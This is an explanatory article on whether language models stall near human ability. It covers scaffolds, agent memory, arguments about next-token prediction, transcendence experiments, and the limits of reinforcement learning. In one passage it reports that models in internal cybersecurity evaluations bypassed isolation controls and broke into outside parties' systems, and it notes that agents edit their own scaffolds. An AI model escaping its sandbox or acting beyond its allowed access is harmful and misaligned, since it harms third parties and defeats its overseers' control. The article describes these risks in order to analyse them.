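# Capability ceilings of language models, and the risks of agents with memory and self-training

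## What do "capability ceiling" and "scaffold" mean?

A capability ceiling is a level of ability that an AI system cannot exceed, or can exceed only with sharply increasing resources. A scaffold is the software around a language model that turns its text into actions. It sends the model instructions, runs the commands the model writes, and stores notes. Some researchers expect language models to stall near human ability because they learn mostly from human writing. If so, further gains must come from the scaffold, stored experience, or other kinds of training, and these may create dangers that the model alone does not pose.

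### Inside a language model

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, its weights. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Training adjusts the weights so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. In symbols, training pushes down the sum

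L = −Σ log p(tokenₜ | all earlier tokens)

Giving the actual next token a probability of 0.5 adds about 0.7 to this sum, and giving it 0.01 adds about 4.6. The formula doesn't measure whether the text is true or good, so where people usually get a fact wrong, the best-scoring prediction is the wrong fact. A network with only this training is called a base model, or a "foundation model" in some papers. Its weights normally stay fixed after release.

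One run of the network is called a forward pass, and it involves a limited amount of arithmetic. A model can recall a lot in one pass but work out rather little. For example, finding the remainder when one 300-digit number is divided by another takes far more dependent steps than a single pass allows, though a patient person could do it on paper. Models get round this limit by writing the steps down. Each token they write becomes input to the next pass, so a page of written reasoning (a chain of thought) spreads the work over hundreds of passes. Models can do less without written reasoning. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which covers 43 benchmarks, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 50% reliability without it on questions that take people roughly three minutes. That length has doubled about every year since 2019. Human times in this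 kind of work deserve some caution, because Redwood Research had another language model estimate them for an earlier measurement on easy maths problems.

The context window is the maximum number of tokens that the network can handle in one call, input and output together. Anthropic lists windows of 200,000 and 1 million tokens (very roughly 150,000 and 750,000 English words) for Claude Code, its coding agent. Anything outside the window has no effect on the output unless training has already built it into the weights.

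Developers rarely release a base model as it is. They fine-tune it by continuing its training on a smaller, carefully chosen set of examples, such as good answers to common questions. The model is still learning to imitate examples. In reinforcement learning, the model instead produces many attempts at a task, a verifier (a software test, a proof checker, a human rater or another model) scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This matters a great deal for capability ceilings, because the model can learn from solutions that nobody has written before.

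### One agent, one bug

A language model produces text, so even after this training it can't open a file by itself. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) describes the scaffold as the software that sends the model the user's request, executes the actions specified in its output, and feeds back the results. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) uses the newer word "harness" and expresses the same idea as a formula, "Agent = Model + Harness". Some authors reserve "scaffold" for what engineers assemble before a run and "harness" for what executes it, but Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, find that the two phases are not separate in practice and use one term for the whole layer.

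Suppose a developer tells the agent that the login test is failing and asks for a fix. This example is invented, but the mechanics are those that *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for OpenAI's coding agent.

The scaffold first builds a prompt from standing instructions, a description of each available tool, the rules on which folders the agent may write to, the name of the current folder and, last, the developer's request. The model outputs a request to run the tests, and the scaffold runs them. They fail with an error about a missing connection to Redis, a database program. The scaffold appends that error to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The model outputs a command to start Redis, then a command to run the tests again. One test fails because the code compares two times from different time zones. The model outputs a request to open the file,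 then an edit, then a request to run the tests again. All the tests pass. The model outputs a closing message with no tool call, and the loop ends.

The model produced only text. The scaffold ran every command, changed the file and determined what the model received at each step. The test suite acted as a verifier, although no training took place. When a test failed, the scaffold included the failure in the next prompt. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) calls this pattern generate-test-repair. Of the 13 open-source coding agents whose source code the paper examines, 11 combined several such patterns. The agents had between zero and 37 tools. In the agent with none, the user does all the navigating.

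Because every prompt contains the previous one, an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls on a long job can fill its context window. Codex then replaces the conversation with a shorter list of items. This step, called compaction, always loses some information. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a design that keeps a complete log outside the context window, on the grounds that it is hard to know which details later steps will need.

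Before the developer closes the session, the agent saves a note to a memory file that the API tests require a local Redis instance. (The example comes from Anthropic's documentation. Claude Code does not normally save the bug fix itself, because it is already visible in the code.) The next session begins with an empty context window. The scaffold loads the top of the notes index, up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, and with that note in the prompt the model can start Redis before its first test run. This is learning in a practical sense, but the model's weights have not changed, and if someone deletes the file the agent will run into the same error again. AAIF's *Agent memory* uses "memory" more broadly, for any information or execution state that persists beyond a single model call. The narrower sense, information that carries over from one session to the next, is the one that matters for change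 over time.

The model was not trained on either day. Training would happen if its developer collected records of many such sessions, scored each by whether the tests passed, and ran reinforcement learning on the results. This would produce new weights, and the model might then keep checking for Redis without a note. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) lists fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as the established methods of improvement, and defines self-evolution by who controls the learning. A self-evolving agent keeps learning from its own experience without waiting for engineers to choose the data and schedule the updates, as they do in an ordinary pipeline.

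### Whose level, and whose ceiling?

"Human level" has at least three meanings: the ability of a typical person, the ability of the best expert in a field, and the pooled knowledge of humanity. Suppose a model can recall every chemistry paper but never proposes a reaction that nobody has written down. It is far above the typical person and probably beats the best living chemist on breadth of recall, but it has added nothing to what chemists collectively know. Two observers could agree on these facts and still disagree about whether the model is superhuman. The ambiguity is worse for language models than for, say, chess programs, because language models are trained on text from millions of authors, so the "human level" in their data is not the level of any one person.

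A claim about a capability ceiling should specify whether it applies to a training method, a model or a system. A claim about a training method covers every model that could be built with it, at any size. A claim about a model covers one set of weights, and a claim about a system covers those weights together with a scaffold, tools and stored notes.

Chess illustrates the difference between the limits of a training method, a model and a system. Suppose that predicting the text of human games could never produce play above the level of a strong club player. If a model trained this way is given access to a chess engine, the system can beat any human, but the model itself is no better than before. If the model is instead trained by reinforcement learning on games against itself, its new weights may play far better than a club player. The limit on text prediction would still hold, because a different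 method produced the gain. The claim "it has passed human level" is therefore true of the system in the first case and of the model in the second, but not of text prediction in either.

The engine example is a bit too easy, because the engine does all the playing. In most real work the contributions are harder to separate, and a poor score may reflect the scaffold more than the model. Gertler and colleagues cite a test of 50 mobile-software tasks on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one coding scaffold and 12% in another. That is one task against six, and the two scaffolds may not have used equal amounts of computing, so the sixfold ratio is weak evidence. On the hard tasks of CORE-Bench, a benchmark about reproducing published research, GPT-4o solved 6.7% in a general-purpose scaffold and 21.5% in one built for the job. Anyone who had seen only the lower number might have mistaken a limit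 of the system for a limit of the model. Because a score shows only the minimum a model can do, testers who argue for a ceiling need to show that they tried hard to draw out more, an effort known as elicitation.

The boundary between model and scaffold also moves. Anthropic's engineers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up work too early as it neared the end of its context window, so they made the scaffold reset the window. Claude Opus 4.5 no longer behaved this way, which made the reset code useless. Gertler and colleagues exclude weights, training data and the files an agent works on from their definition of the harness, but they concede that the line is not always sharp, since developers now train models together with particular scaffolds. Zhang (2026) goes further in *Language Models will be Scaffolds*. He points out that the field once defined a language model as a probabilistic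 function from text to text, and that a network inside a scaffold also fits this definition. He has a point about the definition, but the old distinction is worth keeping for arguments about ceilings. If "model" also covers the scaffold, readers can't tell from "the model has stalled" which part has stopped improving.

### The two claims

In December 2023, the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt combined two claims that people had often discussed separately. He argued that base models get their abilities by emulating human text, so making them bigger and better should bring them to roughly human level. Around that level, emulation would stop driving progress, and further gains would have to come from scaffolding and fine-tuning, probably more slowly. By fine-tuning he meant any further adjustment of the weights towards some measure of success, including reinforcement learning. He did not rule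 out that a scaled-up base model could do some superhuman things.

Text prediction may have a ceiling near human level, and scaffolds may add a great deal of ability. Either claim could be true without the other. They are connected because, if models stop improving, developers who want more ability will put their effort into scaffolds and into training on something other than human text.

This matters for risk because people outside the company that trained a model can change its scaffold or stored notes at any time, without a training budget. *Self-Evolving Agent Harnesses via Gated Semantic Quality-Diversity* (2026) describes the harness as often the only part that can be adjusted once a model is in use, and presents a method for improving it automatically. In *Co-Evolving Model Weights, Harness, and Task Solutions* (2026), the weights can change along with the harness. As these parts change,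 testing the model at release covers less and less of the system.

A scaffold affects how a model behaves as well as what it can do. In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity evaluations, OpenAI's models bypassed isolation controls and broke into systems belonging to outside parties. According to Gertler and colleagues, OpenAI later reported that the measured tendency to attack out-of-scope systems could fall more than a hundredfold under its production harness and system prompt, compared with the research set-up. The figure comes from OpenAI's own preliminary experiments with one evaluation, and Gertler and colleagues warn against reading it as a general safety multiplier. Even a much smaller effect would mean that editing the scaffold changes how dangerous the agent is, and coding agents already write parts of their own scaffolds.

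This worry applies whether or not capabilities have a ceiling. If base models keep improving well past human experts, the same scaffolds and notes will be used with a stronger model, and the risks of the stronger model will add to those of the scaffolds and notes.

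## Does learning from human text limit a model to human ability?

Cotton-Barratt thought it was a mistake in principle to project the rapid improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-4 past the human level, because a base model gets its abilities from the people who wrote its training text. Cotton-Barratt was answering the common argument that the human level has no special meaning for a machine, so a system that improves quickly as it nears human performance should keep improving quickly after passing it, as chess programs did.

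### The emulation argument

He ranks three predictors of text from best to worst. The first is an imaginary black box that gives the true distribution of human writing, meaning the probability of every possible continuation of every possible opening. This includes text that people could easily have written but didn't. The second is the best neural network that anyone could train on existing text with a large but finite amount of computing. The third is the kind of base model that companies have built so far, which has seen less text and fits it less closely. A bigger training run moves an actual model towards the best trainable network, which itself only approximates the black box.

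The best trainable network is too small to fully model every author's mind. It also learns about the world only through text, so it has little to go on when only a few people have written about a subject, or when most of them described it badly. An actual model performs worse than the best trainable network. Cotton-Barratt compares it to a drunk version of that network, and each new generation to a slightly more sober one.

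A base model can explain contract law because lawyers have explained it in writing, and a better model reproduces those explanations more faithfully. Once the reproductions are about as good as the originals, reproducing them more faithfully adds little. Progress from better imitation should therefore slow down somewhere near the best human performance.

The black box itself would not be limited to human level. Cotton-Barratt expects it to predict individual people extremely well and to tell which hypothetical scientific theories are plausible next steps, perhaps drawing on more knowledge than humanity has. That knowledge would be difficult to get out, because a predictor gives the likely continuation of a prompt, which is only sometimes the correct one. A document that begins by describing a radically new technology is more likely to be fiction or a mistake than a report from a more advanced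 civilisation, and a perfect predictor would continue it accordingly.

He also makes an exception for abilities that belong to the training process, such as learning a language or generalising from patterns, which could pass human level without any slowdown. The exception doesn't cover knowing the law or giving strategic advice, because the model learns those from the people who wrote its training text.

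A reader objected that the limit of predicting human text is superintelligence, and Cotton-Barratt replied that his claim was about the trend line, which he expected to bend near human level but not to stop there. Refuting him would therefore take more than a single superhuman result. Successive versions of a base model, with no other training, would have to keep improving at the old pace, well past the best human writers, at the things people write about. Such evidence is hard to get because developers give almost every model they release some other training as well.

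### Predicting a text can be harder than writing it

Eight months before Cotton-Barratt's essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) against the idea that learning from human text limits a model to human ability. He asks the reader to imagine a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. The person who wrote the page could easily produce each line by multiplying two primes. A model predicting the text from left to right gets the product first and has to factor it to predict the primes. For large primes, factoring is hard enough to protect bank transactions.

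More ordinary text is also harder to predict than to write. A scientist writing a results section only has to record what happened in the laboratory, while a predictor has to work out in advance how the experiment will turn out. Similarly, a person can misremember a date without any effort, but only someone who knew that person very well could predict which wrong date they would give. Yudkowsky compares such a predictor to an actress who plays a character's errors without being as error-prone as the character. He argues that text prediction keeps rewarding greater ability long after a model has reached human level.

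This is correct, and Cotton-Barratt already grants it when describing the black box, but it leaves open what an actual network will learn. Training changes the weights in small steps, each of which has to reduce the prediction error a little. A network therefore acquires a skill only if the skill fits inside it and partial versions already help. Factoring meets neither condition, because a complete method needs far more steps than a forward pass allows and a partial one doesn't improve prediction. Yudkowsky himself says that GPT models obviously won't manage it for sizable primes.

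Critics of the post argued that the difficulty of doing a task perfectly does not show what a program trained on it has learned. Their example was a version of rock-paper-scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, so by that standard the game is harder than proving Fermat's last theorem, yet a program trained on it would learn to win only a third of the time.

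The same reasoning weakens the example about errors. If many people make the same slip in long division, a model may predict it most efficiently by carrying out the same faulty procedure, which is imitation. If a slip is random, no realistic amount of ability will predict it, and a network with limited capacity does better to use that capacity for something else. So a system whose only task is prediction can still end up working largely by imitation. One review under Yudkowsky's post criticizes this gap, since the title is about what GPT models are but the body establishes only what their training task is.

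Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* similarly distinguishes a system's task from its nature, and notes that people are predictors too, because they predict what they will sense next. This comparison supports both sides. It shows that a prediction task can produce real understanding. But predicting the senses is as open-ended as predicting internet text, and brains that do it constantly still have only human ability.

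### Sutskever's imaginary person

In March 2023, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested that next-token prediction might never surpass human ability. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, disagreed. He said a good enough network could be asked what a person with great insight, wisdom and capability would do, even if no such person existed. He argued that to predict ordinary people well, the network must have worked out how their thoughts and feelings produce their behaviour, and that it could then extrapolate to someone with far greater mental ability. He thought this would work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

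Unlike the prime numbers example, Sutskever's claim is about what networks learn, but he offered it as a conjecture and gave no experiment. For it to hold, training must produce a model of what makes people capable that is detailed enough to stay accurate for people more capable than any real person. The prompt must then get the network to use that model, and Cotton-Barratt's point about fiction applies to this second step. Ordinary people wrote all the existing text about impossibly wise characters, so the most likely continuation is a novelist's idea of wisdom.

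There is also a limit to what even a superb reasoner could learn from text. Human writing is useful for training because it packs a lot of knowledge about the world into few words, but it can't contain the results of observations nobody has made. A superb reasoner could get further than people have with the same evidence, probably much further in mathematics, where evidence matters less. In medicine or chemistry it would soon need new experiments. One part of Sutskever's second interview with Patel is headed "Why humans generalize better than models". If that heading is right, it would be odd to expect today's networks to extrapolate beyond real people.

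### Records that nobody composed

A good deal of training text wasn't written by people, such as weather-station readings, server logs, DNA sequences and the output of statistical software. How well people can continue a column of barometer readings has no bearing on how well a network can learn to do it. Such learning is plausible because even partial skill improves prediction. A network that has learned the daily cycle of temperature predicts better than one that hasn't, and one that has also learned how weather fronts pass does better still.

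Human authors also often record things they don't understand, as an instrument does. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* gives an example, credited to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of doctors writing up patients with a new disease. A bat farmer comes in with a cough, and days later the doctor notes a fever. The doctor only had to write down the fever, but a model has to predict it, which requires finding regularities in the disease. If the model finds enough of them, it has something like a theory that none of the doctors had.

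This argument is better than the one about prime numbers, because every regularity the model finds reduces its error. But the model may not state the theory it has learned when asked. Suppose the doctors who wrote the case histories all blame bad air. The model might predict a patient's course from a half-finished case history better than any of them. If asked "What causes this disease?", it would still answer "bad air", because that is what a doctor would write.

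Machine records and case histories show that a text predictor can outperform people at particular tasks, but not that this improves its other abilities. Training on weather data would help a model exceed human ability at legal argument only if skill at one carried over to the other, and none of these arguments comes with evidence that it does. The arguments therefore don't refute Cotton-Barratt's claim, which was about abilities that models get by emulating people.

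### What prediction has actually taught

Two experiments bear directly on the step from "the training task rewards it" to "the model learns it".

Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, measured how well people do the task language models are trained on. Sixty people played a game in which they guessed the next token of a random web text, saw the right answer and moved on to the next one. Over 18,530 guesses, they averaged 29% accuracy. GPT-3 scored 56% on the same data. GPT-Neo-125M, which has less than a thousandth as many weights as GPT-3, beat every player. Practice didn't help much. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, about five hours of work, and ended up between 26% and 32%.

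Tokens are awkward units for people, and the gap between people and models shrank considerably when Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words. A single best guess doesn't reflect the rest of a model's probabilities, so they also ran a second game, in which 54 people judged how likely one candidate token was compared with another. People again did worse than fairly small models, but this estimate of human performance rests on the questionable assumption that all the players shared the same beliefs and played optimally.

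Yudkowsky was right that models can keep improving at text prediction beyond human level, and small models passed that level years ago. Yet researchers at the time rated language models below people at answering questions and writing code. Almost all of the improvement in useful ability from GPT-2 to GPT-4 came in models that already predicted text better than people do. Being better than people at prediction is therefore weak evidence that a model is better at anything else. Some of the models' advantage in prediction may come from mundane knowledge, such as how often rare names occur.

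In the other experiment, training failed to produce a simple skill that the task rewards. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, used a star-shaped map, with several separate paths leading out from a centre. The model is given the links in shuffled order, along with the centre and a goal at the end of one path, and has to write out the route from the centre to the goal. An easy method is to start at the goal, trace the links back to the centre and reverse the result.

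Training doesn't lead to that method. When a model trains on the fourth stop of a route, its input already includes the correct third stop, so it only has to look up the link that leads onward. This shortcut works for every stop except the first one after the centre, where several paths begin. Choosing that stop correctly requires knowing the whole route, but the model doesn't learn whole routes from the later stops because it can already predict them with the shortcut. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its trainer. When the model has to produce a route by itself, it isn't given the correct earlier stops. Both a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and Mamba, a different design, failed on new maps of the kind they had trained on.

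Bachmann and Nagarajan distinguish this failure from the more familiar complaint that small errors add up. With a 1% chance of error per token, the chance of at least one error in 200 tokens is more than 86%. A scaffold that checks the output and backtracks can often fix such errors, because the model has the right plan and only slips while carrying it out. On the star maps, the model has no such plan to recover, though the maps are small enough that a program could try every path.

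The star map is artificial, and the failure depends on the order in which the model writes the route. If it wrote the route from the goal back to the centre, every stop would follow from a single link. Training the model to predict several tokens at once also solved the problem in some settings. The result shows that a model can fail to learn a skill that is easy, useful for prediction and within the network's capacity, but it doesn't prove that language models can't plan.

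### How a copy can beat its sources

The replies so far depend on the text containing something better than its authors. A simpler possibility is that a model outperforms its authors by combining what it learns from each of them. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) defines transcendence as a model scoring higher, on average, than the best of the experts who produced its training data.

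They begin with a case in which this is impossible. Suppose that k experts answer questions, that each question is equally likely to go to any of them, and that a model with unlimited data learns the resulting mixture perfectly. If fᵢ(y|x) is the probability that expert i gives answer y to question x, the model learns the average

f(y|x) = (1/k) Σ fᵢ(y|x)

If software then draws answers from the model at these probabilities, the model's expected score is the average of the experts' expected scores. An average can't be higher than the largest number in it, so the model's expected score can't be higher than the best expert's. This proves the emulation argument for this setting.

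The way around this limit is to change the learned probabilities before drawing an answer. Most software that runs language models can do this with a setting called temperature (τ). The usual rule raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At τ = 1 nothing changes. Lower temperatures favour the likelier answers, and near zero the software almost always picks the likeliest one.

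For example, three chess players might face a position with one best move. Each finds it 40% of the time and otherwise plays a favourite blunder, which is different for each player. A model that imitates all three gives the best move a probability of 0.4 and each blunder 0.2. Sampling at temperature 0.5 squares these probabilities, to 0.16 and 0.04, and rescales them to sum to 1, so the model plays the best move 57% of the time (0.16 / 0.28). If all three players favour the same blunder, it starts with a probability of 0.6, and the model plays the best move only 31% of the time (0.16 / 0.52).

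| Temperature | Chance of the best move, three different blunders | Chance of the best move, one shared blunder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (learned probabilities) | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 84% | 16% |
| Near 0 (top choice) | 100% | 0% |

The right-hand column also describes a model of any one of these players. Lowering the temperature on a single player makes him worse, because his favourite move is a blunder. Pooling the players first is what helps, since the best move is the only thing they have in common. Low temperature amounts to a majority vote, and it inherits the weakness of majority votes when voters share a mistake. (One expert is enough if his errors are scattered at random over many moves, which Zhang and colleagues prove as a separate case.)

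Zhang and colleagues tested this on real chess with networks of 50 million weights. The data came from about a billion games played on the website Lichess in 2023, and each network was trained only on games between players below a certain rating. The networks learned to predict the text of the games one character at a time, without being given the board, the rules or anyone's rating. Each network then played 300 games against Stockfish, a standard chess engine, at three of its weaker settings.

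At a temperature close to zero, the networks that learned from players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a rating of about 1500. At temperature 1 this advantage disappeared, as the theorem predicts. The network that learned from players rated up to 1500 did not outperform those players at any temperature.

Most of the improvement came from a few critical positions. Against Stockfish's easiest setting, lowering the temperature raised the 1000-rated network's estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, and by more than 5 in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players play sensibly for a while and then blunder in different ways. It isn't the extrapolation Sutskever described, because nobody asked the network to play like someone stronger.

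Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure at 1500 to a lack of variety. They suggest that a 1000-rated player may play roughly like a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player in this way. The stronger players' moves did vary less in the positions the team could compare, but these were mostly openings and endgames because positions from the middle of a game rarely recur. Alternatively, 1500 might be the limit for a network of this size that can't see the board, since two networks with quite different sources both stopped at about that rating. Training larger networks on the same games would help distinguish between the two explanations.

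### Three routes past the best expert

Some of the same researchers later dropped the assumption that every question is equally likely to go to any expert. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes denoising, selection and generalization as three ways for a model to outdo each of its sources. To test these, the researchers invented a world of fictional people, places and relations, so that no model could know the facts beforehand, and had simulated experts write about it.

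Denoising works like a majority vote. In one experiment, each of 100 experts was right about only 20% of the facts, and their errors were random. A version of GPT-2 trained on their writing answered over 80% of questions correctly when it gave its top choice. When it sampled answers at temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to 20%.

Selection works even when most people share a misconception, as long as those who know better write more about the subject. Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions and 10% of cryptography questions correctly, and a cryptographer has the opposite scores. On a mixed exam, both get 50%. If each wrote 80% of the text in their own field, a model that samples from what it learned would get 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10%, or 74%. This doesn't require a low temperature, because the theorem about averages no longer applies. If both wrote equally about the two fields,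 the model would score 50%. In the experiment, models trained on data from experts who each knew 1% or 10% of the facts reached almost perfect accuracy, provided there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew.

This is probably the main reason chatbots seem superhuman in breadth. For the same reason, we can expect trouble on subjects where ill-informed people write more than well-informed people, which might include nutrition.

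Generalization covers questions that no single expert can answer. For example, if one expert knows which company employs Ada and another knows which city that company is in, neither can name the city where Ada's employer is based. Abreu and colleagues trained a version of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights on the single facts, together with 80,000 combined facts whose two halves were both known to the same expert. The model scored 34% on combinations of facts from different experts, compared with 20% for guessing from which words tend to occur together. More varied phrasing raised the score to 37%. The model scored over 60% when it wrote out the intermediate step, because each step then required only a fact that at least one expert had stated.

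The score of 34% is low for a model that had learned the single facts almost perfectly. Combining knowledge inside one forward pass was the hardest of the three routes. It improved steadily with the number of worked examples, but the experts could supply only a limited number. This route is also the only one that leads to statements nobody had made before, and even those follow directly from two facts that somebody had written down.

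Neither paper shows a model discovering anything beyond that. Zhang and colleagues expected people to cite their result as a sign of coming superintelligence, and caution that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not. Abreu and colleagues list "skill discovery" among the things their framework leaves out. In all of these experiments, the experts supplied the right answer or each half of it. If the experts share a false belief, as most chemists once did about phlogiston, lowering the temperature only makes the model repeat it more consistently.

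Recombining known ideas can still produce new results. AGI Friday reports that Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, distinguishes between solving an open problem by connecting it to an idea from another subfield and solving it by building a new mathematical structure. AI has already done the first, on a geometry question called the unit distance problem. Making that connection, which people had not made, looks like a much harder version of finding the city where Ada's employer is based. But today's leading models have also trained on scored attempts at problems, so we can't infer from their successes how far text alone would have taken them.

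## Have models trained by reinforcement learning passed human ability?

Models trained partly by reinforcement learning have done a few things that no person had done, most clearly in mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Testers still found them weaker than people at work that calls for judgement in November 2026. Cotton-Barratt's argument about emulation doesn't imply a limit on this kind of training, because a model's score doesn't depend on what people have written. But reinforcement learning has other limits, because something has to check the answers, and the model has to get some of them right before it can learn from them.

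### Learning from scored attempts

To train a model on competition mathematics, developers collect problems whose answers they know. A program serves as the verifier. It compares the final answer of each attempt with the known one and gives a score of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, write the goal as the highest possible average score:

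J(θ) = E[r], where r = V(x, y) is either 0 or 1

Here θ stands for the weights, x for a problem, y for the model's solution and V for the verifier. No human solution appears in the formula. V scores a proof 1 if it is valid and 0 if it is not, whether or not a mathematician would have written it, which in principle removes the emulation limit.

The most common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt's score with those of other attempts at the same problem, as *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. If right attempts score 1 and wrong ones 0, and two out of eight are right, the average score is 0.25. Each right attempt is then 0.75 above average and each wrong one 0.25 below, so training makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. (The usual version also rescales these differences.) If all eight are wrong, every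 score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

An older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, gets its scores from a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer. Human judgement limits this method, since people can't reliably prefer a correct proof they don't understand. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes replacing human feedback with verifiers as an improvement. Verifiers that compare final answers with known ones work only on problems somebody has already solved, but software tests, proof checks and simulator scores, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also mentions, don't need a known answer.

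No program can check whether a merger is wise or whether a research question deserves a year's work. *SARL* (2026) describes reinforcement learning's dependence on checkable answers as a bottleneck, and proposes rewarding the structure of a model's reasoning instead. But well-structured reasoning can reach a false conclusion, so this encourages true conclusions less directly than rewarding correct answers does.

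Even with a perfect verifier, learning can't start until the model succeeds at least once. If it solves a problem 2% of the time, a group of eight attempts contains a success about 15% of the time, often enough to learn from. If it solves the problem once in 100,000 attempts, developers would need about 12,500 groups to see one success.

Yue and colleagues point to Go and Atari games, where programs trained by reinforcement learning found new strategies and surpassed people. A Go program that plays against itself always faces an opponent of its own strength, so it wins about half its games and gets a useful score however weak or strong it is. A hard mathematics problem doesn't adjust to the model's ability in this way, which makes it harder for a language model to start learning.

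### Better odds or new abilities?

A model that learns only from its own successes could already produce every solution that training rewards, if only by luck. Perhaps reinforcement learning just makes it produce them more often. Researchers study this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

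pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model solves an algebra problem 2% of the time and a geometry problem 2% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves the algebra problem 60% of the time and the geometry problem never. Averaging over the two problems gives these results:

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 30% |
| 10 | 18% | 50% |
| 35 | 51% | 50% |
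| 200 | 98% | 50% |

Training has made the model much more useful to someone who wants one answer, but less useful to someone who can check 200 answers.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They compared base models (Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights, and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion) to versions that other teams had trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. The trained versions consistently did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues saw the same crossover in programming, with models of 7 and 14 billion weights, and on mathematics problems with pictures.

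A model that gets hundreds of attempts might guess a numerical answer correctly, so the team read the reasoning behind right answers to the hardest problems. The base model had solved 25 of the hardest problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, at least once, and it had reasoned properly in at least one solution to 24 of them. The same was true for 5 out of 6 problems from AIME 2024, a much harder competition, leaving out one ambiguous case. Luck can't explain the programming results either, because a guess almost never passes a full set of software tests.

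The base models also solved nearly all the problems that the trained models solved. During one training run, accuracy on a single attempt at the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell. Six training algorithms gave similar results.

Some of the lost breadth comes from less varied answers. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) describes "entropy collapse", in which a model becomes overconfident early in training and stops exploring other approaches. Yue and colleagues tried to undo this by raising the temperature of a trained model until its answers varied as much as the base model's. This helped slightly, but the base model still did better.

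These experiments are good evidence about small models that answer in a single reply after fairly modest amounts of training, but weaker evidence about the largest systems. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more training would let a model overtake its base model, and suggest that practice over many turns with tools might supply the new experience their models lacked. Pass@k is also a generous measure of ability. Yue and colleagues concede that random typing would solve any of these problems given an astronomical number of attempts, so the comparison is meaningful only when the number of attempts is realistic. They argue that 128 or 1,024 is.

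In the same study, distillation, which fine-tunes a model on solutions written by a stronger one, did broaden a small model's ability. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that learned from DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its base at every number of attempts. DeepSeek-R1 had itself learned by reinforcement learning, but from a stronger starting point, so the comparison can't show where DeepSeek-R1's better methods came from.

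In 2026, some researchers accepted this diagnosis and looked for a way around the problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* points out that a model learns nothing from ordinary training on problems just beyond its reach, because none of its attempts succeed. The paper argues that training needs some outside structure before the scores become informative, and that a curriculum can then take a model beyond what its base model can do.

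A curriculum could teach a model to solve problems that it would almost never solve before training. Suppose a model gets one kind of reasoning step right 10% of the time. It would get all six steps of a six-step problem right once in a million attempts, so training on that problem alone would almost never produce a correct answer to reinforce. Training could start with one-step problems instead, where one attempt in ten succeeds. If this raises the success rate per step to 90%, the model will solve the six-step problem 53% of the time. The base model had a 0.1% chance of solving it even once in 1,000 attempts. It could already do each step some of the time, but for practical purposes the solution to the whole problem is new.

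The dispute matters less for long tasks than for short puzzles, because small errors add up. A 1% error rate per step ruins most 200-step tasks if nothing repairs the mistakes. Cutting the rate to 0.1% would let an agent finish 82% of them. Even if reinforcement learning only made models more reliable at things they could already do, it could let them finish long tasks they had almost no chance of finishing before.

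### How long a task can a model finish?

METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems, has the best-known measure of this. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human expert time, at which it should succeed half the time. The tasks come mostly from software work. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the calculation. Testers time people on each task and run the model on it about eight times. They then fit a curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time t:

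p(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b log t))

The numbers a and b differ between models. Success is 50% where log t = a/b, and b determines how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives 80% success.

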